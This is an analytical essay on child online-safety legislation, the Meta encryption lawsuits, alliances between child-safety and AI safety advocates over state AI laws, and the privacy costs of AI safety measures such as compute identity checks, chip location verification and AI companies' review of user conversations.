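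More than 90 groups opposed the first version of the Kids Online Safety Act. LGBTQ organisations feared that a conservative state attorney general would treat information about gender identity as a danger to children's mental health. In a 2023 video, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke of protecting children "from the transgender in this culture". In February 2024 the sponsors rewrote the bill's duty of care so that it applied to design features and only the FTC could enforce it. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and several other LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition.

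The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future kept opposing the bill. The groups that changed position had mainly worried about who would enforce the duty, which an amendment could change, while those that stayed opposed objected to the duty itself. A recommendation system is a design feature, but what it recommends is speech, and a company can't make its recommendations less harmful without deciding which posts are harmful. This is a serious objection to the parts of the bill that concern mental health, but a much weaker one to a rule against suggesting children's accounts to adult strangers. The FTC's members are also presidential appointees, so a future president might control its decisions.

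With the opposition split, the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. Ron Wyden, Mike Lee and the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul voted against it. Wyden could not block it alone because the majority leader had given it floor time, which EARN IT never got. House leaders feared it would harm free expression and let it die.

On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own version inside a larger package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) counts provisions from 14 earlier proposals in the package, which omits the duty of care. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), the Senate sponsors called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". The Senate Commerce Committee approved their version, which includes the duty, by voice vote on 5 August.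 Neither chamber has accepted the other's bill.

Dropping the duty did not win over the digital-rights groups either, because they also object to age checks. The Senate sponsors wrote into their bill that it does not require age verification. But a company that must treat minors differently will want to know which users are minors, and it can find out only by collecting more information about everybody. CT Mirror reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Commerce Committee to start instead by limiting the data companies collect, at least about children.

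### STOP CSAM and the repeal of Section 230

The STOP CSAM Act is the closest successor to EARN IT. Dick Durbin introduced it in 2023 and again, with Josh Hawley, in May 2025. EARN IT would have exposed companies to differing state laws, while this bill would let victims sue under federal law a company that recklessly hosts abuse material or helps others exploit children. Doing so knowingly would be a crime.

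The dispute is again about recklessness and encryption. Suppose a victim's lawyer tells an encrypted messaging service that one of its accounts is circulating images of the victim. The service can't see the messages, so it does nothing, and the victim sues. The bill gives the company a defence if removing the images was "technologically impossible" without compromising encryption, but the company has to prove it. The EFF considers this defence expensive and insufficient because a service would have to fight a lawsuit to use it. The group also fears that a complaint might count as knowledge under the criminal provisions even if the company couldn't check it. The defence protects companies better than EARN IT's last encryption clause, which would have let a jury treat encryption as evidence against them. But it would help WhatsApp more than a small competitor, which the cost of a lawsuit might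 put out of business.

The sponsors had strengthened the bill's protections for encryption by early 2024, but Wyden still blocked unanimous consent that February. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a coalition complained that the version introduced in 2025 dropped several privacy protections from the earlier one. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill anyway in June 2025, and it has been on the Senate's calendar since the 26th of that month. That November, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the ACLU asked senators to refuse unanimous consent again, in *Civil Rights Organizations Oppose the Inclusion of a “Reckless” Standard* (2025). Refusing unanimous consent had also stopped EARN IT in 2020.

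In December 2025 Graham and Blumenthal joined Durbin in sponsoring a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. The deadline is meant to force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. Without one, courts would presumably return to the case law from before 1996, which might disappoint child-safety groups. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) a court treated a service that did not review its users' content much like a bookshop, liable only for what it knew or should have known about. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) another court held a service liable as a publisher because it moderated content. Those rulings would give companies that wanted to avoid lawsuits a reason to stop reviewing content. Section 230 was still in force in July 2026, when it ended the case against Apple.

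### Why some bills passed

| Measure | What sets off the duty | Effect on private messages | Organised opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPORT Act | The company learns of a crime | None | Hardly any | Law, 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | A victim asks for removal | No general search, but no exemption for encryption | Digital-rights groups, without the big platforms | Law, 2025 |
| KOSA | Minors use the service | Little, though age checks reach everyone | Broad until 2024, then split | Passed the Senate in 2024; rival versions in 2026 |
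| STOP CSAM Act | The company is reckless | Encryption is something to defend in court | United on privacy | Waiting in the Senate since June 2025 |
| Online Safety Act, section 121 | Ofcom issues a notice | Could require scanning of encrypted chats | United, including the companies | Law, 2023; no technology accredited by May 2026 |

In the United States, the two laws that passed apply after someone finds or complains about a particular crime or image. Wyden, who had objected to EARN IT and STOP CSAM, let both of these laws through. Privacy groups' warnings about the Take It Down Act were not obviously weaker than their warnings about STOP CSAM, but large companies no longer sided with the groups, and few politicians wanted to defend people who post intimate pictures of others. Five measures are too few to establish a rule, and the Take It Down Act also had the first lady's support, which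 would help most bills.

The scanning power became law in Britain even though opposition there was as united as it ever was against EARN IT. This happened because a British government with a majority controls Parliament's timetable and does not need the consent of every member. The opponents did better afterwards, when the power depended on technical standards that nobody had yet written.

### Messenger and the missing reports

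Meta encrypted Messenger by default in December 2023, after legislators had spent years arguing about the plan, which Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2019. At a 2026 trial in New Mexico, the state showed internal documents in which employees had calculated that the change would affect the company's ability to report about 7.5 million cases of abuse material (Fortune, 2026).

Encryption's effect is hard to isolate. Much of the fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024 came from bundling. When NCMEC counted the bundled incidents separately, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, about 7 million below the previous year's. That drop is very close to the employees' estimate, but it covers every company, and by 2024 Meta had new ways of detecting abuse without reading messages. Encryption probably accounts for a large part of the drop, but nobody outside Meta can say how large.

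Instagram, by contrast, dropped encrypted chats. It had offered them as an option since 2023, but in March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove them, saying that few people used them, and they disappeared on 8 May. In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) finds this explanation unconvincing because users had to turn the feature on themselves and could do so only in some regions. Meta announced the removal in the same month as the New Mexico jury's verdict, and carried it out while a judge there was considering whether to restrict the feature. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the decision, but Meta had less to lose by giving up a little-used option than by fighting for it.

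### The state cases

In February 2024, Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from encrypting minors' Messenger chats by default. The ACLU and Child USA, a group that works for abuse victims, appeared at the hearing. Meta's witnesses testified that Apple's iMessage, which 80 to 85 percent of young Americans use, had been encrypted since 2011. Meta had left encryption off Messenger Kids, its version for children.

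Judge Joanna Kishner found in the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (9 July 2026) that Nevada was likely to prove that Meta had misled the public. Meta's staff had warned internally that encryption would endanger children, and Meta had briefed Zuckerberg on the issue, but its public documents did not mention the risk. She barred Meta from making false statements or leaving out material facts about the safety of encrypted Messenger for minors in Nevada. But she refused to turn the encryption off, because the state had sued under a consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive selling but not the sale of a product whose seller is honest about it. Nevada can ask again. The evidence dated from March 2024, three months after Meta's change to Messenger's encryption, so it could show what Meta's staff had feared but little about what had happened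 since.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in the week that it began encrypting Messenger by default. He accused the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe while knowing that they helped adults exploit children. Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption*, describes how the state used Messenger's encryption as evidence of harmful design, and warns that the same argument could be used to punish any company for adding a security feature that criminals also use. On 24 March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

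Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order a company to repair. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws on data about the mental health of New Mexico's teenagers, trial testimony and Meta's internal documents. One of the documents reported that in a 2019 test, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. On 6 August, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state was suing over the platforms' design, not what users had posted. Three weeks earlier, a federal judge in California had dismissed the case against Apple on Section 230 grounds.

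PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* describes the remedies. Meta must not recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger or let such adults message minors. Instagram, which was already unencrypted, must stay that way for the five years. Biedscheid left Facebook's encryption unchanged and excluded WhatsApp from the case because it doesn't recommend people or content. He had traced much of the danger to features that introduce strangers to children, so he could order Meta to stop the introductions without anyone reading messages. This was much of what Anderson had wanted from regulators, though it doesn't stop relatives who abuse children or offenders who already know each other.

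He also refused to order any change to Meta's recommendation algorithms as such, citing the First Amendment and Section 230. Although the child-safety side had won the case, he would not make Meta collect personal data from children to check their ages, because the federal law on children's privacy prevents it.

The order on reporting may make later prosecutions harder. The commander of the state's child-exploitation unit testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips", and that police needed a warrant to open about 75% of its New Mexico reports because nobody at Meta had looked at the files. Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material linked to New Mexico users, and to improve its detection rate by at least 5% over five years. Police normally don't need a warrant to look at what a private company has already seen. But a company that searches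 because a court told it to looks more like an agent of the government than one that chooses to, so defence lawyers now have a stronger version of the Fourth Amendment argument than opponents of EARN IT had.

*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta is appealing both the verdict and the order, and that the five-year period can pause during the appeal. A federal trial of claims by 29 attorneys general began later in August. In October Torrez also won a separate privacy case, in which a jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about their data, misinformation and hate speech 43,899,720 times. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). The reduced penalty is still more than 26 times what Meta owes New Mexico in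 the child-safety case.

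## Child-safety groups and AI safety advocates in the same coalitions, 2023 to 2026

Child-safety groups won their biggest victories over Meta through state laws and state courts. AI safety advocates, who want laws to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, also came to rely on the states because Congress had not passed the federal rules they wanted. From 2025, this gave two movements with little shared history a common interest in stopping the federal government from overriding state laws.

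AI safety had only recently become a political cause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The first big attempt to turn these warnings into American law was a California bill, SB 1047.

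### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. The computing threshold was about ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2028 they would have needed outside auditors.

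A June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists 39 supporting organisations, none of them a child-safety group. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic policy, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI. Most of the other supporters were AI safety research groups, start-ups and investors, but they also included a large union, SEIU California. Nearly all the opponents were business associations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, registered as "support if amended".

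That label was misleading in the EFF's case. In its March letter, the EFF (2024) asked legislators to concentrate the bill on a public computing cluster for researchers, which would have meant dropping most of the safety rules. It said the definitions were so vague that only the richest companies could afford to comply, and it objected on privacy grounds to requiring computing providers to check their customers' identities. It also complained that the focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away" from harms that AI was already causing.

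Child-safety support for the bill came late. On 17 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than 3 million families, asked him to sign it. The group argued that parents are always "playing catch up" with dangers such as social media and gun violence, and that this was a rare chance to act first. Its letter did not describe any way in which AI harms children. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the sponsors had by then also won over more unions, at least 180 artists and the National Organization for Women, which had backed EARN IT. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

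### Social media as the precedent

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It required the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It included no power to keep a model off the market and no identity checks. Oakland Privacy supported the bill outright, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, which suggests that at least one privacy group had objected to particular clauses of SB 1047 rather than to regulating catastrophic risk.

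Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, published a letter to Newsom signed by 23 groups, and this time most of them worked on children or young people (Encode AI, 2025). They included Mothers Against Media Addiction; the Children's Advocacy Institute; Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents and lobbies on technology; and Rights4Girls, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of girls. The signatories argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that the same companies were now leading the race in AI and putting their most advanced models into services that millions of young people already used.

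The letter also made the doubtful claim that children "could be living in a safer, healthier world" if rules like these had existed when social media began. It cited Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, as a whistleblower whom such a law would have protected. But SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law itself, and much of what Haugen revealed concerned teenagers' mental health, so a law that narrow would probably not have covered her. The comparison with social media is a good reason to regulate a technology early, but it does not show that this bill would protect children from the harms these groups know best.

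Newsom signed SB 53 five days after the letter, and it took effect in January 2026.

### The ten-year ban

The alliance had formed in Washington by then. In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause into President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, including laws already in force. On 21 May, 77 groups wrote to congressional leaders to object (Common Sense Media, 2025). Four organisations led the letter: Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance, and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. By 28 June the same four had gathered more than 140 signatories, according to Encode AI (2025).

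The second letter covered concerns of both movements. The signatories presented themselves as organisations that knew what the ban would mean "for our children". They said the ban would block state measures including bills on sexualised AI companions, social media recommendation algorithms and whistleblower protections. Of these, child-safety groups cared most about the companions and algorithms, and AI safety advocates had been trying to protect whistleblowers since SB 1047.

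In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to broadband grants because the rules for budget bills exclude provisions that do not affect the budget. Opponents calculated that a state that accepted any of the $500 million in new money could lose its share of the $42.5 billion Congress had already set aside. This worried senators who had no strong views about AI and hurt Cruz's effort.

On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic of the ban. The deal cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and images. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state law forbidding chatbots to have sexual conversations with minors burdens chatbots by design, so a company could argue in court that the exemption does not cover it. More than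 130 organisations made this point in a letter the next day. MacKenzie publicised the letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the deal would also affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She had a political interest in saying so, but the concern was reasonable because New Mexico's case against Meta, which relied partly on Instagram's recommendation algorithm, was still pending.

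Cantwell's office collected the objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text without consulting it. The EFF, which had been unenthusiastic about SB 1047, opposed any federal ban on state AI rules while no federal rules existed. Groups that had fought each other for years over EARN IT now all wanted the Senate to strike the moratorium. After it did, the privacy group EPIC welcomed the vote in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which had organised the survivors' letter for EARN IT, celebrated it in *VICTORY! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium STRUCK DOWN!*.

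Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday 30 June, saying its text could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At about 4:30 the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with even Cruz voting for removal.

Accounts differ on how much child safety contributed to the ban's defeat. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* gives most of the credit to conservatives who distrust large technology companies, among them the activist Mike Davis, who urged listeners to a right-wing podcast to call their senators. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. IAPP's *A view from DC* instead concluded that the dispute between Cruz and Blackburn derailed the ban.

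The 99 to 1 margin doesn't show how close the fight was, because senators had little reason to defend a provision that was about to lose. The outcome depended on a few Republicans. The party held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republicans could carry the vote. After Blackburn changed her mind, a reporter quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted three likely Republican opponents, which left Cruz almost no room to lose more. Arguments about federalism and broadband money had made the count close enough for Blackburn's vote to matter, and she gave the weakness of the child-safety exemption as one of her main reasons for leaving the deal. Catastrophic risk hardly featured in the public case against the ban.

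### Exemptions as an offer

Supporters of pre-emption (overriding state AI laws from Washington) learned from this, and late in 2025 they tried to attach pre-emption to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. More than 250 organisations objected, and Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* lists parents' groups and the Children's Advocacy Institute among them. When that attempt failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December that directed officials to list state AI laws for the Attorney General to challenge and threatened some states' broadband funding.

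The order also asked White House advisers to recommend a federal law to Congress. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws" on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*, which compared the signed order with a leaked draft. This exemption limits what the advisers may ask Congress for, but it does not limit the lawsuits. On those, states had only a statement from David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, according to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*.

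SB 53 had no such protection because it covers catastrophic risk, not child safety. An exemption like this therefore gives child-safety groups a reason to stop defending other groups' laws.

The White House published the recommendation in March 2026 as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Protecting children is the first of its seven subjects and overriding state laws is the last. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would keep some authority over "generally applicable laws", meaning laws not written specifically for AI. A ban on possessing abuse images is generally applicable, because it applies however the image was made. A law on chatbots for children probably isn't, so the framework could put it at the same risk as the 2025 deal did.

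In June the White House went beyond exemptions. It offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which would restrict AI copies of people's voices and faces) and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The offer included nothing on catastrophic risk, but it closely matched what Blackburn had demanded a year earlier, when she said Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws like the Kids Online Safety Act. Free-speech groups objected because they would lose state AI laws and get two measures they had spent years opposing.

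Most of the evidence so far suggests that such offers don't detach child-safety groups. In June 2025 the groups rejected a proposed exemption within a day, and a few months later parents' organisations signed the letter against the defence-bill attempt. They had a good practical reason, since no version had clearly protected the laws they cared about. Nobody has yet offered them a sound exemption, or a strong federal law to replace what states would lose. Several LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act after a single rewrite, so a better offer could well work.

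AI safety advocates could be tempted in the same way. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That blocking power goes well beyond SB 53. An advocate who cares mainly about catastrophe might reasonably accept the bargain, even if states lost their chatbot laws. A House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state laws for three years. One safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In mid-September, McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing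 to regulate AI than before but did not expect quick results.

### Chatbots and fake nudes

The state laws that child-safety groups most wanted to protect concern companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, and "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of somebody into a fake nude.

The main chatbot bill was California's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored in 2025 to protect minors from companion chatbots. More than two dozen organisations supported it in early September (Common Sense Media, *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*, 2025), and two weeks later nearly 70 did (Common Sense Media, *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support*, 2025). The early supporters were children's and consumer groups. OpenAI and the large industry associations lobbied against the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it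 in October and signed a milder chatbot law, SB 243, at the same time.

More of the old opponents have come together over fake nudes. Blackburn cited pictures students had made of classmates when she shared the June 2025 letter, and NCOSE argued against the ban on state AI laws on the grounds that people were already using AI for sexual exploitation. Congress had already dealt with part of the problem in the Take It Down Act, over the objections of digital-rights groups.

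Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make nudified images of people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Banning a product does not require searching private messages, so it avoids the dispute that has held up the CSA Regulation since 2022.

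However, the EU added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported. Those systems include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. Legislators may have had separate reasons for each part, but the result resembles the trade that the White House offered in June, with a new protection against sexual abuse alongside looser rules for much of the rest of the industry.

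### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media decided to take the question to California's voters, and OpenAI prepared its own ballot measure. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each text provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would take effect. So even if a majority voted for the stricter measure, OpenAI could have defeated it by spending enough to win more votes for its own.

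On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Companies would have to use "age assurance" technology to work out which users are children, and provide parental controls. They could not target children with advertising or let chatbots encourage emotional dependence in children or simulate romance with them. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country.

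These terms go beyond what OpenAI had first proposed, and OpenAI had lobbied against a similar bill months before, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* notes. Common Sense Media had a credible threat because voters might have passed its own measure, and it appears to have got a good deal as a result. OpenAI gained too, since it avoided a contest against a children's charity and got a say in rules that would bind its competitors. The measure would also have amended the state constitution, which legislators can't change without voters' approval.

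The measure angered other safety groups. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, which had both worked on laws against deepfakes, said it would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Both had signed the SB 53 letter with Common Sense Media less than four months earlier.

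This is the clearest case so far of a child-safety group making its own deal while its allies objected. The deal involved no exemption from Washington and did not require Common Sense Media to give up its position on SB 53 or pre-emption. Still, it showed that a company could settle children's issues with one well-known member of the coalition without the others' agreement. AI safety advocates had no part in the deal, and the measure did not advance their cause.

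### Whether one cause is using the other

AI safety advocates have a motive to put children at the front of their campaigns, because stories of harmed children move legislators more than forecasts of catastrophe do. The advocates have used such stories. The press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation on the June 2025 letter offered to put journalists in touch with "parent survivors". A sceptic could fairly ask whether the advocates were using the parents' cause to advance their own.

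Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, in effect replied to this when he announced the letter of 28 June. He said that victims and the public had relied on state governments for more than a decade for "what little protection they have" against social media and now AI, and that large technology companies knew they could stall Congress. On this view, both causes depend on the states' power to make laws, so their advocates can sincerely defend it together. The argument holds for pre-emption but is less convincing for SB 53, where the benefit to children was indirect. ParentsTogether Action had been candid, though, when it backed SB 1047 a year earlier. It wrote of "large-scale risks to society" and did not pretend that the bill was about children's use of AI. The children's groups also signed under their own names and had their own reasons for distrusting the companies.

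Another worry is that child safety crowds out catastrophic risk, because legislators who have voted to protect children from chatbots may feel that they have dealt with AI. Common Sense Media was supporting both SB 53, the catastrophic-risk bill, and AB 1064, the children's bill, when they reached Newsom in September 2025. He signed SB 53 and vetoed AB 1064, which is the opposite of crowding out, though this is only one case and SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. The White House's offer of June 2026 fits the worry better. The EFF made the reverse complaint in 2024, that attention to catastrophe came at the expense of present harms.

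Opinion polls don't settle whether the public puts catastrophic risk or child safety first. *California's AI Act Vetoed* reports that the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 65% of Californians supported SB 1047 and more than 80% thought developers should build in safety measures and be accountable for catastrophes. But it is easy to agree that dangerous products should be safe, and the pollsters did not ask people to choose between the two causes.

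Signing a petition takes slightly more effort than answering a poll. More than 7,000 people signed one for SB 1047, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 signed the one it ran with consumer and AI policy groups against the ban on state laws. Because SB 1047 concerned only California, both petitions drew about the same share of the population concerned, roughly one signature for every 5,600 people. Petition totals mostly reflect how hard the organisers worked, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that adding children's groups made the cause more popular with the public. Their help was easier to see in the Senate, where the ban's supporters tried and failed to overcome the child-safety objection by offering concessions.

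## Privacy costs in AI safety proposals, 2023 to 2026

Privacy groups could side with AI safety advocates against a federal ban on state AI laws partly because laws like SB 53 regulate companies without requiring anyone to read private messages. Some other AI safety measures involve watching people. Governments have proposed identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and location checks on advanced chips. AI companies already review their users' conversations and sometimes call the police. Limits on releasing AI models to the public would not involve monitoring anyone directly, but they would leave more people dependent on companies that monitor their users.

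### Identity checks for renting computing power

Developers who don't own thousands of chips rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identities of their biggest customers and report suspicious ones, as banks do. A government could then learn about a risky training run before it finished.

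The American version began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers because hackers abroad were renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would have required companies to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so the rule would also have affected an American renting a small server for a personal website. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. The department does not appear to have finished the rule.

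California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required cloud companies to collect similar details, along with the customer's business purpose, and keep them for seven years. But it covered only customers who bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models, so it would not have affected someone renting a server to publish an anonymous blog. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, which would take 10,000 chips roughly 290 days, assuming each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in training.

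The EFF's privacy objection to the California checks fits the Commerce Department's rule much better, because a dissident or a whistleblower might well rent a small server and have good reason to hide. But a developer could stay under a high threshold by splitting one training run among several cloud companies, as money launderers split deposits. Preventing this would require lowering the threshold or pooling customer records, and either would bring back the privacy problem.

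### Location checks in chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. It does not appear to have become law.

The best-known way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up.

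The check collects a rough location and nothing about what the chip is computing, and it mostly concerns data-centre owners. That may be why the large civil-liberties groups seem to have said little about it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, used their arguments instead. In August 2025 its head of security rejected "kill switches" and back doors, citing the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to give the US government a spare key to encrypted phone calls. That December, Nvidia announced its own optional location software. The Clipper Chip is a weak comparison for location checks, because it would have exposed what people said. The comparison has more force against proposals to disable chips remotely, and the 2023 export rules also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that people buy for gaming.

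### How AI companies review conversations

AI companies' review of user conversations affects far more people than the checks on computing power and chips, and it required no new law. The companies receive every message in readable form because their models need the text to generate a reply.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that the company sent the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others to a small team of reviewers. The team could ban the user and could tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. The explanation came well into a long post about mental health, and Al-Sibai described a furious public reaction.

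OpenAI gave more detail the following April in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags conversations that show signs of trouble, using classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and lists of blocked terms. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or refer the case to investigators, who notify the police if they judge the risk imminent and credible under set criteria. Users can appeal against a ban. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a warning about acute distress, but they can't read the chats. OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations its staff read or how many users it had reported.

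### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it, but had not told the police. Edelson, an American law firm that sues technology companies, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees had looked at the account and some had wanted to contact the police.

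Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa within weeks. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would make the changes itself if the company did not, according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, replied in a letter that the account had not shown the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a date. It would have reported the account under the new criteria.

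She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. The ban had not kept the killer off ChatGPT. It had also left OpenAI unable to monitor the first account, and it had given the police no information. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed the criteria before February, it could have looked again at people it had already banned.

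OpenAI also faces a growing number of lawsuits. Plaintiffs in new suits reported in early September allege that its global affairs team, which handles its politics and public image, overruled a recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued in California over the failure to warn (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

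These suits could change companies' behaviour even if no one orders them to search, much as opponents of the EARN IT Act feared that liability would. OpenAI is being sued because it monitored a user, found something concerning and did not report it. A company that reports too many people faces less legal risk, since a user who gets an unnecessary police visit is less likely to sue and would probably win less. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise reporting more or monitoring users less.

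A Florida arrest that autumn showed the opposite danger. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), police said that the safety systems of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had flagged a woman's threats against a sheriff's office and that a person had then reviewed them. Anthropic had not confirmed the account. The woman faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). The case may depend on whether typing a threat to a chatbot is different from writing one in a paper diary, where it reaches nobody. If the threats were serious, the system worked as the Canadian ministers wanted it to.

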